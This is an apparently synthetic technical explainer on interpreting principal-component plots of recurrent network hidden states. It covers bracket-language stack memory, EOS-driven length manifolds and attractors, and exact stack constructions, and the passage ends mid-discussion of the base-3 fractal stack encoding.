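# Reading stack memory and length tracking from principal-component plots of recurrent hidden states

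## What is plotted when a recurrent network's hidden states are projected?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything the network retains about earlier items has to be in that vector, so researchers study it to learn what the network remembers. A hidden state may have tens, hundreds or thousands of entries, too many to plot directly. The usual solution is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a large collection of hidden states varies most. Projecting the states onto the first two directions gives a scatter plot. From such plots, researchers have concluded that networks keep track of open brackets, whether a subject was singular or plural, and how far into a sequence they are.

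### The hidden state

At step t the network combines the previous hidden state with the current input:

$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$

The function F is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. A second, simpler function turns $h_t$ into an output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next symbol. If two sequences lead to the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to any later input, so any past difference that matters for later outputs must appear as a difference between their hidden states.

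Architectures differ in the update function F. The simple recurrent network, often called an Elman network, takes a weighted sum of the input and the previous state and squashes each entry into the range from -1 to 1, so each step overwrites the whole vector. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate vector in much the same way, then blends it with the old state, entry by entry, in proportions set by a learned gate, so an entry can stay almost unchanged for many steps.

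The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the cell state $c_t$. The new cell state is the sum of the old one, scaled down by one gate, and new content, scaled by another. The hidden state is then $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is a third gate and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) describe this third gate as the main thing the GRU lacks, since a GRU exposes its full content at every step while an LSTM can hold some of it back. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out that an entry of the LSTM's cell state can increase by one at every step without limit, whereas the entries of a GRU's state stay between -1 and 1.

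An LSTM has two state vectors that can be plotted, the hidden state and the cell state. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) plotted hidden states in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) joined the hidden and cell states into one vector before analysing them in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*. The choice can change what is visible in the plot. The tanh used to compute the hidden state turns a cell entry of 3 into 0.995 and a cell entry of 10 into 1.000 to three decimals, so a count that is obvious in the cell state may be hard to see in the hidden state.

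### Brackets, stacks and the end of a sequence

Memory is hard to study in ordinary text because nobody can say exactly what a network should remember at a given word. Researchers can specify this exactly for artificial languages of brackets. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Dyck-(k,m), a family of languages whose strings are well-nested brackets of k types, with at most m brackets open at any one time. "Well-nested" means that each closing bracket matches the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The paper limits the depth to m because human language also nests only shallowly, with clauses rarely embedded in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

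The stack state is the ordered list of open brackets at a given point, with the most recent at the top. The stack depth is the number of brackets in that list, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For the string `( [ ( ) ] )`, the stack states and depths are as follows, with the top of the stack on the right.

| Symbol | Stack state afterwards | Stack depth |
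|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 |
| `(` | `( [ (` | 3 |
| `)` | `( [` | 2 |
| `]` | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | empty | 0 |

The string belongs to Dyck-(2,m) for every m ≥ 3, but not to Dyck-(2,2), because three brackets are open after the third symbol.

Depth is a much coarser description than stack state. With two bracket types and a depth limit of four, there are five possible depths and 31 stack states. The states `( [` and `[ [` have the same depth and the same top bracket, so they permit the same next symbols. They differ only in which bracket must be closed after the top one. A network that had learned only to count depth could predict when a string may end but not which kind of bracket to close. A plot that clearly shows depth is therefore weaker evidence of stack memory than one that shows stack states, and descriptions of such plots need to distinguish the two.

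The standard way to end a sequence in a language model is with an end-of-sequence token, EOS, which the model can predict like any other symbol. Chung and colleagues explain that the probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its symbols in order, with EOS as the last factor, so one model can cover sequences of every length. In a Dyck language, the string may end only when the stack is empty. Newman and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without EOS (+EOS and -EOS models) and found that the token affects the geometry of the hidden states.

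### From vectors to a picture

PCA, which can be applied to a recurrent network's hidden states, is much older than neural networks. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, trace it to the statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling.

The analyst freezes the trained network's weights, runs it over many sequences, and saves the hidden state after every symbol. The saved states from all sequences and positions go into one table, with a row for each state and a column for each hidden unit. Newman and colleagues trained a 20-unit LSTM on 10,000 strings of Dyck-(2,4), each 88 to 116 symbols long, and one full pass over those strings yields around a million rows.

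Next the analyst subtracts from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. Call the centred table X, with n rows. The covariance matrix is

$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X$

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual hidden units, and its other entries measure how far pairs of units rise and fall together. (Software usually divides by n - 1. This changes neither the directions nor the percentages.)

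The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions a for which $Ca = \lambda a$. The eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along that direction. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as hidden units. A state's horizontal coordinate on the plot is the dot product of its centred vector with the first component, and its vertical coordinate is the dot product with the second. The explained variance of the plot is $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

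Suppose a network with two hidden units processes the string `( [ ] )` and passes through the four states below. Their mean is (0.4, 0.4).

| Symbol | Hidden state | After centring | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| `[` | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.28 | -0.14 |
| `]` | (0.3, 0.1) | (-0.1, -0.3) | -0.28 | 0.14 |
| `)` | (0.1, 0.3) | (-0.3, -0.1) | -0.28 | -0.14 |

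Each unit has variance 0.05 and their covariance is 0.03. The first eigenvector is the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.08, and the second is (1, -1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.02. The first component therefore explains 0.08/0.10, or 80 per cent, of the variance. Two of the four states project onto it at 0.28 and the other two at -0.28.

The calculation cannot show what the two pairs mean, because its only input was the table of hidden states. The analyst adds symbols, positions and stack states afterwards as colours, which do not move the points. When the four points are coloured by token, the first axis separates opening brackets from closing ones. When they are coloured by position, the same axis separates the first half of the string from the second just as cleanly. It does not separate the points by stack depth, because the two states at depth 1 lie on opposite sides. Real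 studies use colour in the same way. Newman and colleagues coloured one plot of their bracket networks by position in the sequence and another by stack state, and each colouring showed something the other did not.

The axes depend on which states went into the table. Suppose two more states from some other string, (0.9, -0.1) and (-0.1, 0.9), are added to the toy example. The mean stays the same, but the direction (1, -1)/√2 now carries 77 per cent of the variance and becomes the first component. The previous first component falls from 80 per cent to 23 per cent and becomes the second. A plot made from short strings and a plot made from long ones may therefore have different axes even when they come from the same model. The safe way to compare them is to compute the components once and project both sets of states onto them. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima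 point out, so two plots that are mirror images contain the same information.

Explained variance roughly indicates how much a plot omits. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70 per cent as a common, if subjective, threshold for deciding how many components to keep, though people who want a plot often just use two. In Newman and colleagues' bracket networks, two components come close to that threshold, explaining 67.52 per cent of the variance for the +EOS model and 62.27 per cent for the -EOS model. For networks that translated German into English, the figure was about 3 per cent, and Newman and colleagues left those plots out.

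A high percentage of explained variance does not guarantee that the plot shows what matters. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) lists among the method's assumptions that the directions of large variance contain the interesting dynamics. This is reasonable for a physical measurement in which the small variation is mostly noise. In a trained network, however, the output function may use a small variation, and the study that brought PCA into this field contains an example.

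### Elman's trajectories

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) tested whether a network with no built-in grammar could represent clauses inside clauses, which symbolic theories of language generally handled with a stack or similar working store. He trained a simple recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in artificial English sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The vocabulary had 23 items, including a full stop to end each sentence. Each item had its own arbitrary code, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun, a verb, singular or plural. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, even across an intervening relative clause.

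Elman trained the network on four successive sets of 10,000 sentences, raising the share with relative clauses from none to 75 per cent. He had found in pilot work that the network failed when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. However, the later paper *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* reports that networks can learn such languages without starting on simplified input, and that holding back the complex sentences often makes learning harder. Training in stages did not affect how he made his plots.

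Elman froze the weights, passed the training set through the network, saved the hidden vectors and computed their principal components. He then ran matched sentences through the network and plotted the hidden state's trajectory from word to word. Many later plots instead show only a cloud of pooled points.

The second component encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart throughout the identical relative clause, and came together after the main verb. This is still a very good example of what a projection can show, because the paths differ for exactly as long as the task requires the subject's number. The plane of the first and third components separated verbs according to whether they required, allowed, or excluded an object.

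Clause embedding was visible in the plane of the first and eleventh principal components. A simple sentence traced a path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced roughly the same path, shifted left and slightly down, and a clause nested inside it shifted the path again. Elman interpreted this shift as a systematic code for depth of embedding. The code held for about three levels and then degraded, which hurt performance most on sentences with clauses in the middle, where the network still had to match a later verb to an earlier subject.

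The eleventh component ranks well below the first two by variance, so plotting only those two would have missed the view in which depth was clearest. But seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs of axes, and Elman found his by looking through the trajectories, so the pattern could partly be due to chance. His matched sentences partly address this concern, as does his report that the displacement recurred in all sentences of the same grammatical form. He did not alter a hidden state to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. He also warned that the picture could be incomplete, because PCA is linear while later layers of a network may combine the components non-linearly.

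Elman concluded that a network of this kind can represent hierarchical structure without a traditional stack, where each stored item remains a separate object that the system can retrieve unchanged. He compared his network to a combination lock, in which each number moves the lock into a new state and the final state depends on the whole series, although none of the numbers is physically in it. He also found that the network represented successive relative clauses differently even in cases where the prediction task did not require it. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had seen the same in networks trained on finite-state grammars, whose hidden states also recorded the path that led to them. Hidden states can therefore contain distinctions that the task does not require, and a projection will display those too.

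The method has since become routine. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) calls it extremely common in the analysis of brain recordings and notes that it is also used on trained recurrent networks. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, treat sentences as trajectories through hidden-state space, much as Elman did, and find a separate cluster for each kind of user request in a balanced dataset. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a network learned to remember a location on a track, and its states, plotted on the first two components, came to form a loop that matched positions on the track. The paper adds that such analyses are correlative and that it is unclear whether the low-dimensional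 picture is enough to explain the computation.

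## What did the plots show in networks trained on nested brackets?

Newman and colleagues plotted bracket networks as part of their work on neural language models' tendency to end outputs too early when the correct output is longer than anything in training. On such outputs, a model can produce the wrong symbols or stop in the wrong place, and earlier researchers had separated these two failures by blocking the end-of-sequence (EOS) token at test time. Newman and colleagues also removed EOS from the training data to test whether a network becomes better at producing a sequence's content if it never has to predict the sequence's end.

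### The training strings

Newman and colleagues generated strings of Dyck-(2,4), Dyck-(2,6) and Dyck-(2,8) by a random walk on stack depth. When the stack is empty, the generator either ends the string or opens a bracket. At the maximum depth it must close a bracket, and in between it opens or closes one with equal probability. Each time it opens a bracket, it picks one of the two types at random. Because this procedure alone produces mostly very short strings, they set a minimum length that was long enough for the walk to go from an empty stack to a full one and back about three times. This prevents a network from succeeding with a simple trick, such as remembering the first few brackets in order to close the last few.

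The networks for each language were single-layer LSTMs with 5m hidden units, in +EOS and -EOS versions. Training continued until every network closed brackets perfectly on new strings of the training lengths. The test strings were about ten times longer but no more deeply nested.

| Language | Hidden units | Training strings | Training length | Test length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,4) | 20 | 10,000 | 88–116 | 950–1,050 |
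| Dyck-(2,6) | 30 | 100,000 | 184–228 | 1,840–2,280 |
| Dyck-(2,8) | 40 | 1,000,000 | 328–396 | 3,280–3,960 |

The minimum length of the training strings matters for reading the plots. A Dyck-(2,4) string may legally end whenever the stack is empty, but no training string ended before symbol 88. In the +EOS training data, an empty stack at symbol 40 always led to another opening bracket, while an empty stack at symbol 100 sometimes led to EOS. Because the stack state is the same in both cases, a network needs some record of how many symbols have passed to predict EOS well. It has to carry that record through every stack state along the way, since it has no separate place to store a count.

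### Closing brackets on long strings

Newman and colleagues used a measure of success from Hewitt and colleagues. At each point where a closing bracket is legal, the network succeeds if it gives the correct type more than 80 per cent of the total probability it gives to closing brackets. For example, if closing brackets receive 20 per cent of the network's probability, the correct one has to receive more than 16 per cent. Newman and colleagues computed the success rate separately for each distance between an opening bracket and its partner, then averaged over distances. Most partners are close together, so a plain average would mostly have measured the easy cases.

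In these scores, a long distance with a handful of examples counts as much as a short one with thousands, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that the network mishandled 40 per cent of the brackets. A network that always split its probability evenly between the two types would score zero, not 0.5.

Newman and colleagues also reported perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. The table shows both measures on the long strings, each the median of five training runs.

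| Language | Closing score, +EOS | Closing score, -EOS | Perplexity, +EOS | Perplexity, -EOS | Lowest possible perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,4) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 7.09 | 2.93 | 2.38 |
| Dyck-(2,6) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 5.14 | 2.60 | 2.52 |
| Dyck-(2,8) | 0.68 | 0.96 | 5.24 | 2.68 | 2.59 |

The last column follows from the generating rule. A long random walk between depth 0 and depth m spends a fraction 1/(2m) of its time at each end and the rest in between. With an empty stack, and setting EOS aside, the only uncertainty is which of two brackets opens next, which is 1 bit. At full depth there is none. In between, the next symbol is the one legal closing bracket with probability 1/2 or either opening bracket with probability 1/4, which comes to 1.5 bits. For m = 4 the average is

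$\frac{1}{8}(1) + \frac{3}{4}(1.5) + \frac{1}{8}(0) = 1.25$ bits,

and $2^{1.25} \approx 2.38$. On strings of the training lengths the two kinds of network reached 2.39 and 2.38, so both had learned the language about as well as anything could.

On long strings, perplexity rose a little above the optimum for the -EOS networks and far above it for the +EOS networks. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four brackets and EOS would have a perplexity of 5. All three +EOS figures are worse than that, so these networks were giving very low probability to symbols that then occurred. Part of the increase could come from probability misplaced on EOS, which training had made likely when the stack was empty late in a string. But the closing score, which compares only closing brackets with one another, also dropped, so either the memory of the open brackets had decayed or the networks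 could no longer use it.

### Clusters and length manifolds

The published plots come from the Dyck-(2,4) networks. In both the +EOS and the -EOS network, the hidden states form clusters, and the state moves between clusters as brackets open and close. Colouring by stack state shows that the clusters follow the list of open brackets, not just its length. The first component roughly gives the type of the bracket at the top of the stack, with one type on the left and the other on the right. An ideal stack that gave its top bracket the most weight would produce the same split. The empty stack has its own cluster at the bottom of each plot, centred at zero on the horizontal axis, as one would expect when there is no top bracket to shift it left or right.

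It makes sense that the top bracket accounts for so much of the variance, because it alone determines which closing bracket is legal now, while the brackets underneath matter only later. It is harder to judge how well the plane separates those deeper brackets. Dyck-(2,4) has 31 stack states, about a third of the variance lies outside the plot, and Newman and colleagues reported no measure of how cleanly the clusters separate or how many of the 31 states have their own cluster.

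Colouring the same points by position shows how the two networks differ. In the +EOS network, states with the same brackets open form an elongated cluster, with states from early in the string toward one end and later states toward the other. Newman and colleagues called these clusters length manifolds. They saw none in the -EOS network on strings of the training lengths.

When Newman and colleagues plotted the long strings, the +EOS network's late states crowded at the tips of the length manifolds or fell outside the region of the training states, and transitions between clusters became unreliable. The -EOS network's states also showed some elongation, but much less disorder. They proposed that the network's update rule breaks down near the ends of the length manifolds because the hidden state never moved past them during training.

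This reading is attractive because it connects a visible pattern in the plot with a measured result in the output. It also fits how LSTMs work. Their gates depend on the previous hidden state, and training adjusts them only for states that occur during training. If position moves the state steadily in one direction, a string ten times longer than the training strings will move it into a region where the gates were never fitted.

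### SCAN and the length attractor

The second experiment used SCAN, an artificial dataset by Lake and Baroni in which a network translates instructions for an imaginary robot into sequences of actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes TURN_LEFT WALK TURN_LEFT WALK. Instructions have at most nine words, but outputs range from one to 48 actions because words like "around" and "thrice" multiply the number of actions. In the standard length split, a network trains on outputs of up to 22 actions and then has to produce longer ones.

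The split is harder than its description suggests. Instructions of the form "walk around left thrice" need 24 actions on their own, so none appear in the training set. About 80 per cent of the test examples include one. Newman and colleagues therefore made ten more splits, with cutoffs between 24 and 40 actions, to let progressively more of these instructions into training. Their network consisted of two LSTMs, each with two layers of 200 units. The first read the instruction, and the second, the decoder, wrote the actions.

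To score what the networks wrote separately from when they stopped, the researchers supplied the correct output length. They set the probability of EOS to zero in the +EOS network, let both networks write to the required length, and counted exact matches. At the 22-action cutoff, the +EOS network scored 0.18 and the -EOS network 0.61. The scores were 0.71 and 0.83 at a cutoff of 26, and 0.84 and 1.00 at 32. The networks also made different kinds of errors. Given "look around left thrice", both wrote the first sixteen actions correctly. The -EOS network then kept turning and looking to the end, while the +EOS network stopped turning and produced a disordered mix of LOOK and JUMP.

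Two components explain only 29.83 per cent of the variance in the +EOS decoder and 27.78 per cent in the -EOS decoder, but the plots are still readable. The hidden states cluster by the action the network has to produce, and the +EOS network has an additional cluster for EOS. Once EOS becomes the most likely prediction, the hidden state enters that cluster and stays there. Newman and colleagues called this a length attractor. The -EOS network has no such cluster, and its hidden states keep moving among the action clusters.

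Once the hidden state enters the EOS cluster, it does not leave. In some of the plots, Newman and colleagues fed the network the correct actions at every step, so its own mistakes cannot have kept the state there. No training sequence continued past EOS, so training never adjusted the weights to bring the state back out, and this may be enough to explain why it stays. The existence of the cluster is not much of a discovery. The decoder scores each token by a linear function of the hidden state, so the states where EOS scores highest always form a single connected region, whatever the network has learned.

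The paths of individual sequences also suggest that the network does not always stop at the greatest length it saw in training. In one example with 48 actions, the state reached the attractor only at position 33, well past the training limit of 22. Newman and colleagues chose these examples by hand but describe them as representative. They concluded that the +EOS network has some ability to go beyond its training lengths, which the attractor then suppresses. Both networks show evidence of tracking position, but this is not necessarily a problem because the task requires it. To obey "thrice", a network must keep count of what it has already done.

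An earlier result hinted that networks trained with EOS can still handle longer sequences. Lake and Baroni had trained a small GRU with EOS in the usual way, blocked EOS at test time, and reached 60.2 per cent on the 22-action split, about the same as the -EOS LSTM. Newman and colleagues suggested, without training a GRU to check, that GRUs may never form a length attractor because they are worse than LSTMs at counting.

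The most direct reply concerns Transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state and instead receive an explicit code for each token's position. Newman and colleagues had also trained Transformers on SCAN and again found that EOS usually hurt. There were exceptions, such as at a cutoff of 25, where the +EOS Transformer scored 0.69 and the one without EOS scored 0.67. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, kept EOS in training but changed the position code to give the network the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. They did not give the network the output length. Their best version, which reuses the same weights in every layer, got every test item right at all cutoffs from 26 upwards, while the same network with absolute positions never exceeded 0.35 at those cutoffs.

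At the 22-action cutoff the score was still only 0.20, which Csordás and colleagues attributed to the missing type of instruction. Their result shows that a network can train with EOS and still produce correct output beyond its training lengths, which suggests that the problem lies in how the network represents position rather than in the token. The result is not evidence about the shape of an LSTM's hidden states. A recurrent network receives no position code that an engineer could replace with a better one, so it must learn any representation of position it uses.

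### Translation

The effect more or less disappeared in the third experiment. Newman and colleagues used 500,000 German-to-English translation pairs, training on English sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and testing on longer ones. They removed the final punctuation so that a full stop could not stand in for EOS. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, and ended each translation at the length that gave it the best score.

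For LSTMs, the -EOS version gained 0.50 points at the shortest cutoff and 0.78 at the middle one, and lost 0.22 at the longest. For Transformers, the changes were -0.22, 1.32 and 0.25. Blocking EOS at test time had a much larger effect. At the shortest cutoff, it raised the ordinary +EOS LSTM's score from 1.75 to 4.64, and leaving EOS out of training as well added only another 0.50 points. Newman and colleagues suspected that real sentences contain other clues to length, so that a network learns to track length with or without EOS.

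Two components explained only about 3 per cent of the variance, so a plot of them was not useful for checking that suspicion. Even if no length manifolds were visible in such a plot, they could easily lie in the other 97 per cent.

### Did the length manifolds cause the failure?

Newman and colleagues make the strong causal claim that +EOS models fail because they "unnecessarily stratify their hidden states" by position or get stuck in length attractors. But they manipulated the presence of EOS, which changed both the geometry and the performance. This result is compatible with the geometry causing the failure, but also with both being effects of whatever else the network learned in order to predict EOS.

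"Unnecessarily" is also questionable, because tracking position helped to predict EOS in these training strings, which never ended before symbol 88, even though Dyck-(2,4) as a language doesn't require it. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that the training data gave their +EOS networks evidence of an ending only after a long stretch of symbols. Hewitt and colleagues had also trained LSTMs with an end symbol, but on strings of any length from one symbol up to a maximum. Their generator could end a string whenever the stack was empty, so the right moment to predict the end depended almost entirely on the stack. With enough training data, those networks closed brackets almost perfectly on strings up to twice the training maximum, even with 128 bracket types, where only 31 per cent of the stack states in the test strings had occurred in training. Twice the length is a much milder test than ten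 times, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the comparison suggests that the harm comes from having to predict EOS at particular lengths, and perhaps not from EOS itself.

The -EOS networks' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Their elongated clusters on long strings indicate that they also track length to some extent. Newman and colleagues attribute this to the training strings, which all had to end with an empty stack. Closing brackets therefore became more common near the maximum length, and a network could improve its predictions by tracking how close the end was. The researchers tested this by cutting a random number of symbols off the end of the -EOS training strings, which removes the clue. The closing score on long strings then rose from 0.86, 0.98 and 0.96 to 1.0 in all three languages.

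This result is probably the study's best evidence that learning to track length causes the errors, because EOS was absent throughout and only the clue to length changed. But the evidence comes from changing the training data, not from plots. Newman and colleagues published no plots of the networks trained on cut strings, so the paper doesn't show whether the remaining elongation disappeared along with the errors. The result also suggests that some later summaries are too simple. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, describes the original finding as EOS introducing an implicit counter of sequence length, but networks without EOS can learn such a counter from other features of their data.

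The study also used a probe, a linear classifier that predicted from the hidden state after each symbol whether the string could legally end there. It was always right on the training lengths. Its accuracies on the long strings, again medians of five runs, were as follows.

| Language | +EOS | -EOS | Always answering "cannot end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2,4) | 0.90 | 0.92 | about 0.88 |
| Dyck-(2,6) | 0.95 | 1.0 | about 0.92 |
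| Dyck-(2,8) | 0.97 | 1.0 | about 0.94 |

Newman and colleagues thought the lower +EOS figures reflected the disorder in the plots. The last column, again calculated from the random walk, makes this hard to accept for Dyck-(2,4), the language they plotted. The stack is empty only about one-eighth of the time, so a classifier could ignore the hidden state and still be right at nearly 88 per cent of positions. Both probes do little better than that and are only two percentage points apart, while the closing scores for the same language are 0.60 and 0.86. Both networks may largely lose track of the empty stack on long strings, with the +EOS network losing the bracket types as well. Alternatively, the information may survive in a form that a linear boundary fitted to shorter strings misses. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. For the two larger languages, the -EOS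 probe is essentially perfect and the +EOS probe is not, which supports their interpretation, but they published no plots of those networks.

Later studies of bracket languages also found that recurrent networks can keep a bounded stack over long strings when the training target does not depend on length. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained LSTMs to predict the set of legal next symbols on strings of 2 to 50 symbols with at most ten open brackets. With two bracket types, the networks predicted every step correctly in 96.0 per cent of strings of 102 to 150 symbols. When the strings had no depth limit, the figure fell to 75.1 per cent, even on shorter strings of 52 to 100 symbols, so depth reduced these networks' accuracy more than length did.

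Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) tested much longer strings in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*. Their network updates its state several times for each symbol. It was trained to predict the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack, or an asterisk when the stack is empty. After training on Dyck-(30,5) strings of at most 40 symbols, it still predicted about 80 per cent of the targets correctly at lengths up to 100,000.

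Newman and colleagues reported clusters for whole stack states, whereas the other two studies plotted stack depth, so neither replicates the original plots. Bhattamishra and colleagues coloured a t-SNE projection (a non-linear method that tries to keep near neighbours together) by depth, and Takashiro and colleagues likewise describe a low-dimensional arrangement ordered by depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues also read individual stack elements from the hidden state, even on strings longer than those in training, but they had trained the network and the classifiers together. Their result shows that an LSTM can hold the stack in a readable form when training rewards it for doing so, but it is weaker evidence about what a network does without that reward.

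Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, later gave a better test of the more general idea that recurrent networks fail when a long input takes them to states they never reached in training. They call this the unexplored states hypothesis. They worked with language models built on newer recurrent architectures such as Mamba, which normally start every sequence from a state of all zeros. In a short additional round of training, they started each sequence from the final state of a different one. For Mamba-2 models pretrained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, 100 such steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training, were enough to keep predictions good up to 32,000 tokens. Starting from random noise helped much less, so the initial states had to resemble ones the network would reach.

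Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also found that the repaired model had larger state vectors than the original at almost every position. Large states were therefore not a problem as long as training had covered that region of state space. If the same holds for brackets, a length manifold would cause errors only beyond the part that training had reached. One could test this by starting +EOS training strings from the final states of other strings, where the stack is already empty. If the network then closed brackets correctly on long strings while its clusters were still elongated, the elongation could not have caused the original failure.

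Newman and colleagues instead proposed penalising the network during training whenever a classifier could read the position from its hidden state. They did not test this, and it would again change the whole network along with the geometry. A more direct test would leave the trained weights unchanged. It would move a hidden state from late in a long string back along its length manifold into the range seen in training, keeping the same brackets on the stack, and check whether the network then closes them correctly. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, made a change of this general kind in networks that copy a sequence a set number of times. The networks then stopped one copy early, with the rest of the output correct, in 94.4 per cent of new sequences.

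## What would an exact stack look like in two dimensions?

A plot from a trained network is easier to judge next to the plot that a perfect stack would give. The two main ways to hold a stack in a vector are to give each open bracket its own group of units and to encode the whole list of open brackets in the digits of a single number. Theorists have built exact networks of both kinds by hand, so one can calculate every state and project it without training anything.

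### One slot per open bracket

Hewitt and colleagues divided the network's memory into m slots, one for each bracket that can be open at once. In their simplest version, each slot has k units, one per bracket type. The unit for the stored bracket's type is 1 and the others are 0. An empty slot is all zeros.

Hewitt and colleagues' simple recurrent network keeps the top of the stack in slot 1. To push a bracket, it copies every slot one place down and writes the new bracket into slot 1. To pop, it copies every slot one place up, which overwrites the old top. Each shift is a matrix multiplication, but a simple network has only one recurrent matrix and cannot swap it for another when the input changes. Hewitt and colleagues solved this by doubling the state, so that one half holds the stack after a push and the other half holds it after a pop. At every step the matrix computes both results,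 and the input symbol adds a large negative number to each unit in the wrong half, so the squashing function sets those units to zero.

As a side effect, the hidden state records whether the last symbol opened or closed a bracket. For example, the stack `(` has one hidden state after the string `(` and another after `( [ ]`. In Dyck-(2,4), 30 stack states can follow an opening bracket and 15 can follow a closing one, so this network has 45 hidden states for 31 stack states. Having more clusters than stack states therefore doesn't mean the memory is faulty.

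The LSTM version instead keeps the bottom of the stack in slot 1, and each stored bracket stays in its slot until the matching closing bracket arrives. For a push, the network sends the new bracket to all m slots, but the input gate opens only at the first free one. For a pop, the forget gate closes at the top slot, which erases it. The cell state holds the whole stack, but the output gate passes only the top bracket to the hidden state, so the other gates can locate the top at the next step. The LSTM needs mk units, compared with 2mk for the simple network.

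For Dyck-(2,4), the hidden state of this ideal LSTM has only nine possible values: one for the empty stack and two for each of the four depths. The stacks `( [` and `[ [` share a hidden state and differ only in the cell state. Anyone who plotted only the hidden states would wrongly conclude that the network no longer stored the lower bracket.

One unit per type is wasteful when there are many bracket types, so Hewitt and colleagues gave each type a binary number, which takes about log k units. The output function has to identify the top bracket from a weighted sum, but if one type has the code 01 and another has 11, a sum that gives weight to the 1 in 01 is equally high for both. Storing each code's complement after it solves this. The codes become 0110 and 1100, and 0110 has two 1s in common with itself but only one with 1100. With some further padding, the simple network needs 6m⌈log₂ k⌉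 - 2m units and the LSTM 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ - m. For 100,000 types and a depth limit of three, the LSTM needs 150 units, whereas a network with a separate unit for every stack state would need around 10²⁰. For two types the binary code uses no fewer units than one unit per type, and Dyck-(2,4) takes 16 units in the simple network and 8 in the LSTM with either encoding.

No method can do much better. There are $k^m$ ways to open m brackets in a row, and each has its own correct closing sequence, so a network that gave two of them the same state would have to get one wrong. A memory of d units with p bits each has at most $2^{dp}$ states, so

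$d \geq \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$

All of this concerns what a network can do. In his companion blog post, *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, Hewitt states that the proof does not show that networks learn to work this way.

Slots alone are not evidence of a stack, either. In *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) showed that the same construction can store the last n - 1 symbols of a string just as compactly, if the output function can compute the next-symbol probabilities from the slots. Such a network puts each new symbol in slot 1, shifts the others along and discards the oldest, so it stores recent symbols without tracking nesting. Svete and colleagues also found that the complements are unnecessary, which removes the difference in size between the simple network and the LSTM.

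### A stack in a single number

The other method needs one unit. Moore (1998), in *Dynamical recognizers*, described a version in base 3. Let x be 0 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. Then

push: $h \to \frac{h}{3} + \frac{2x}{3}$

pop: $h \to 3h - 2x$

Suppose the empty stack is h = 1/2. Pushing `(`, `[` and `(` takes h to 1/6, then 13/18, then 13/54. Popping the three brackets takes it back through 13/18 and 1/6 to exactly 1/2. The top bracket can always be read from h, which is below 1/3 when the bracket is round and above 2/3 when it is square. The possible values lie in a Cantor set, whose gaps keep different stacks apart. This fractal is what remains after removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on.

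If h starts at 0, pushing a round bracket gives 0 again, so one open round bracket has the same state as an empty stack. Tabor (2000), in *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks*, points out this kind of collision and notes that starting at 1/2 avoids it. Bhattamishra and colleagues instead use base 4, with the digits 1 and 3 for the two bracket types, so 0 can represent an empty stack.

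It helps to rewrite the base-3 code with s = -1 for a round bracket and s = +1 for a square one, numbering from the top:

$h = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s_1}{3} + \frac{s_2}{9} + \frac{s_3}{27} + \dots$

Each bracket has a third of the weight of the one above it. In Dyck-(2,4), the closest two of the 31 stack states are 1/81 apart.

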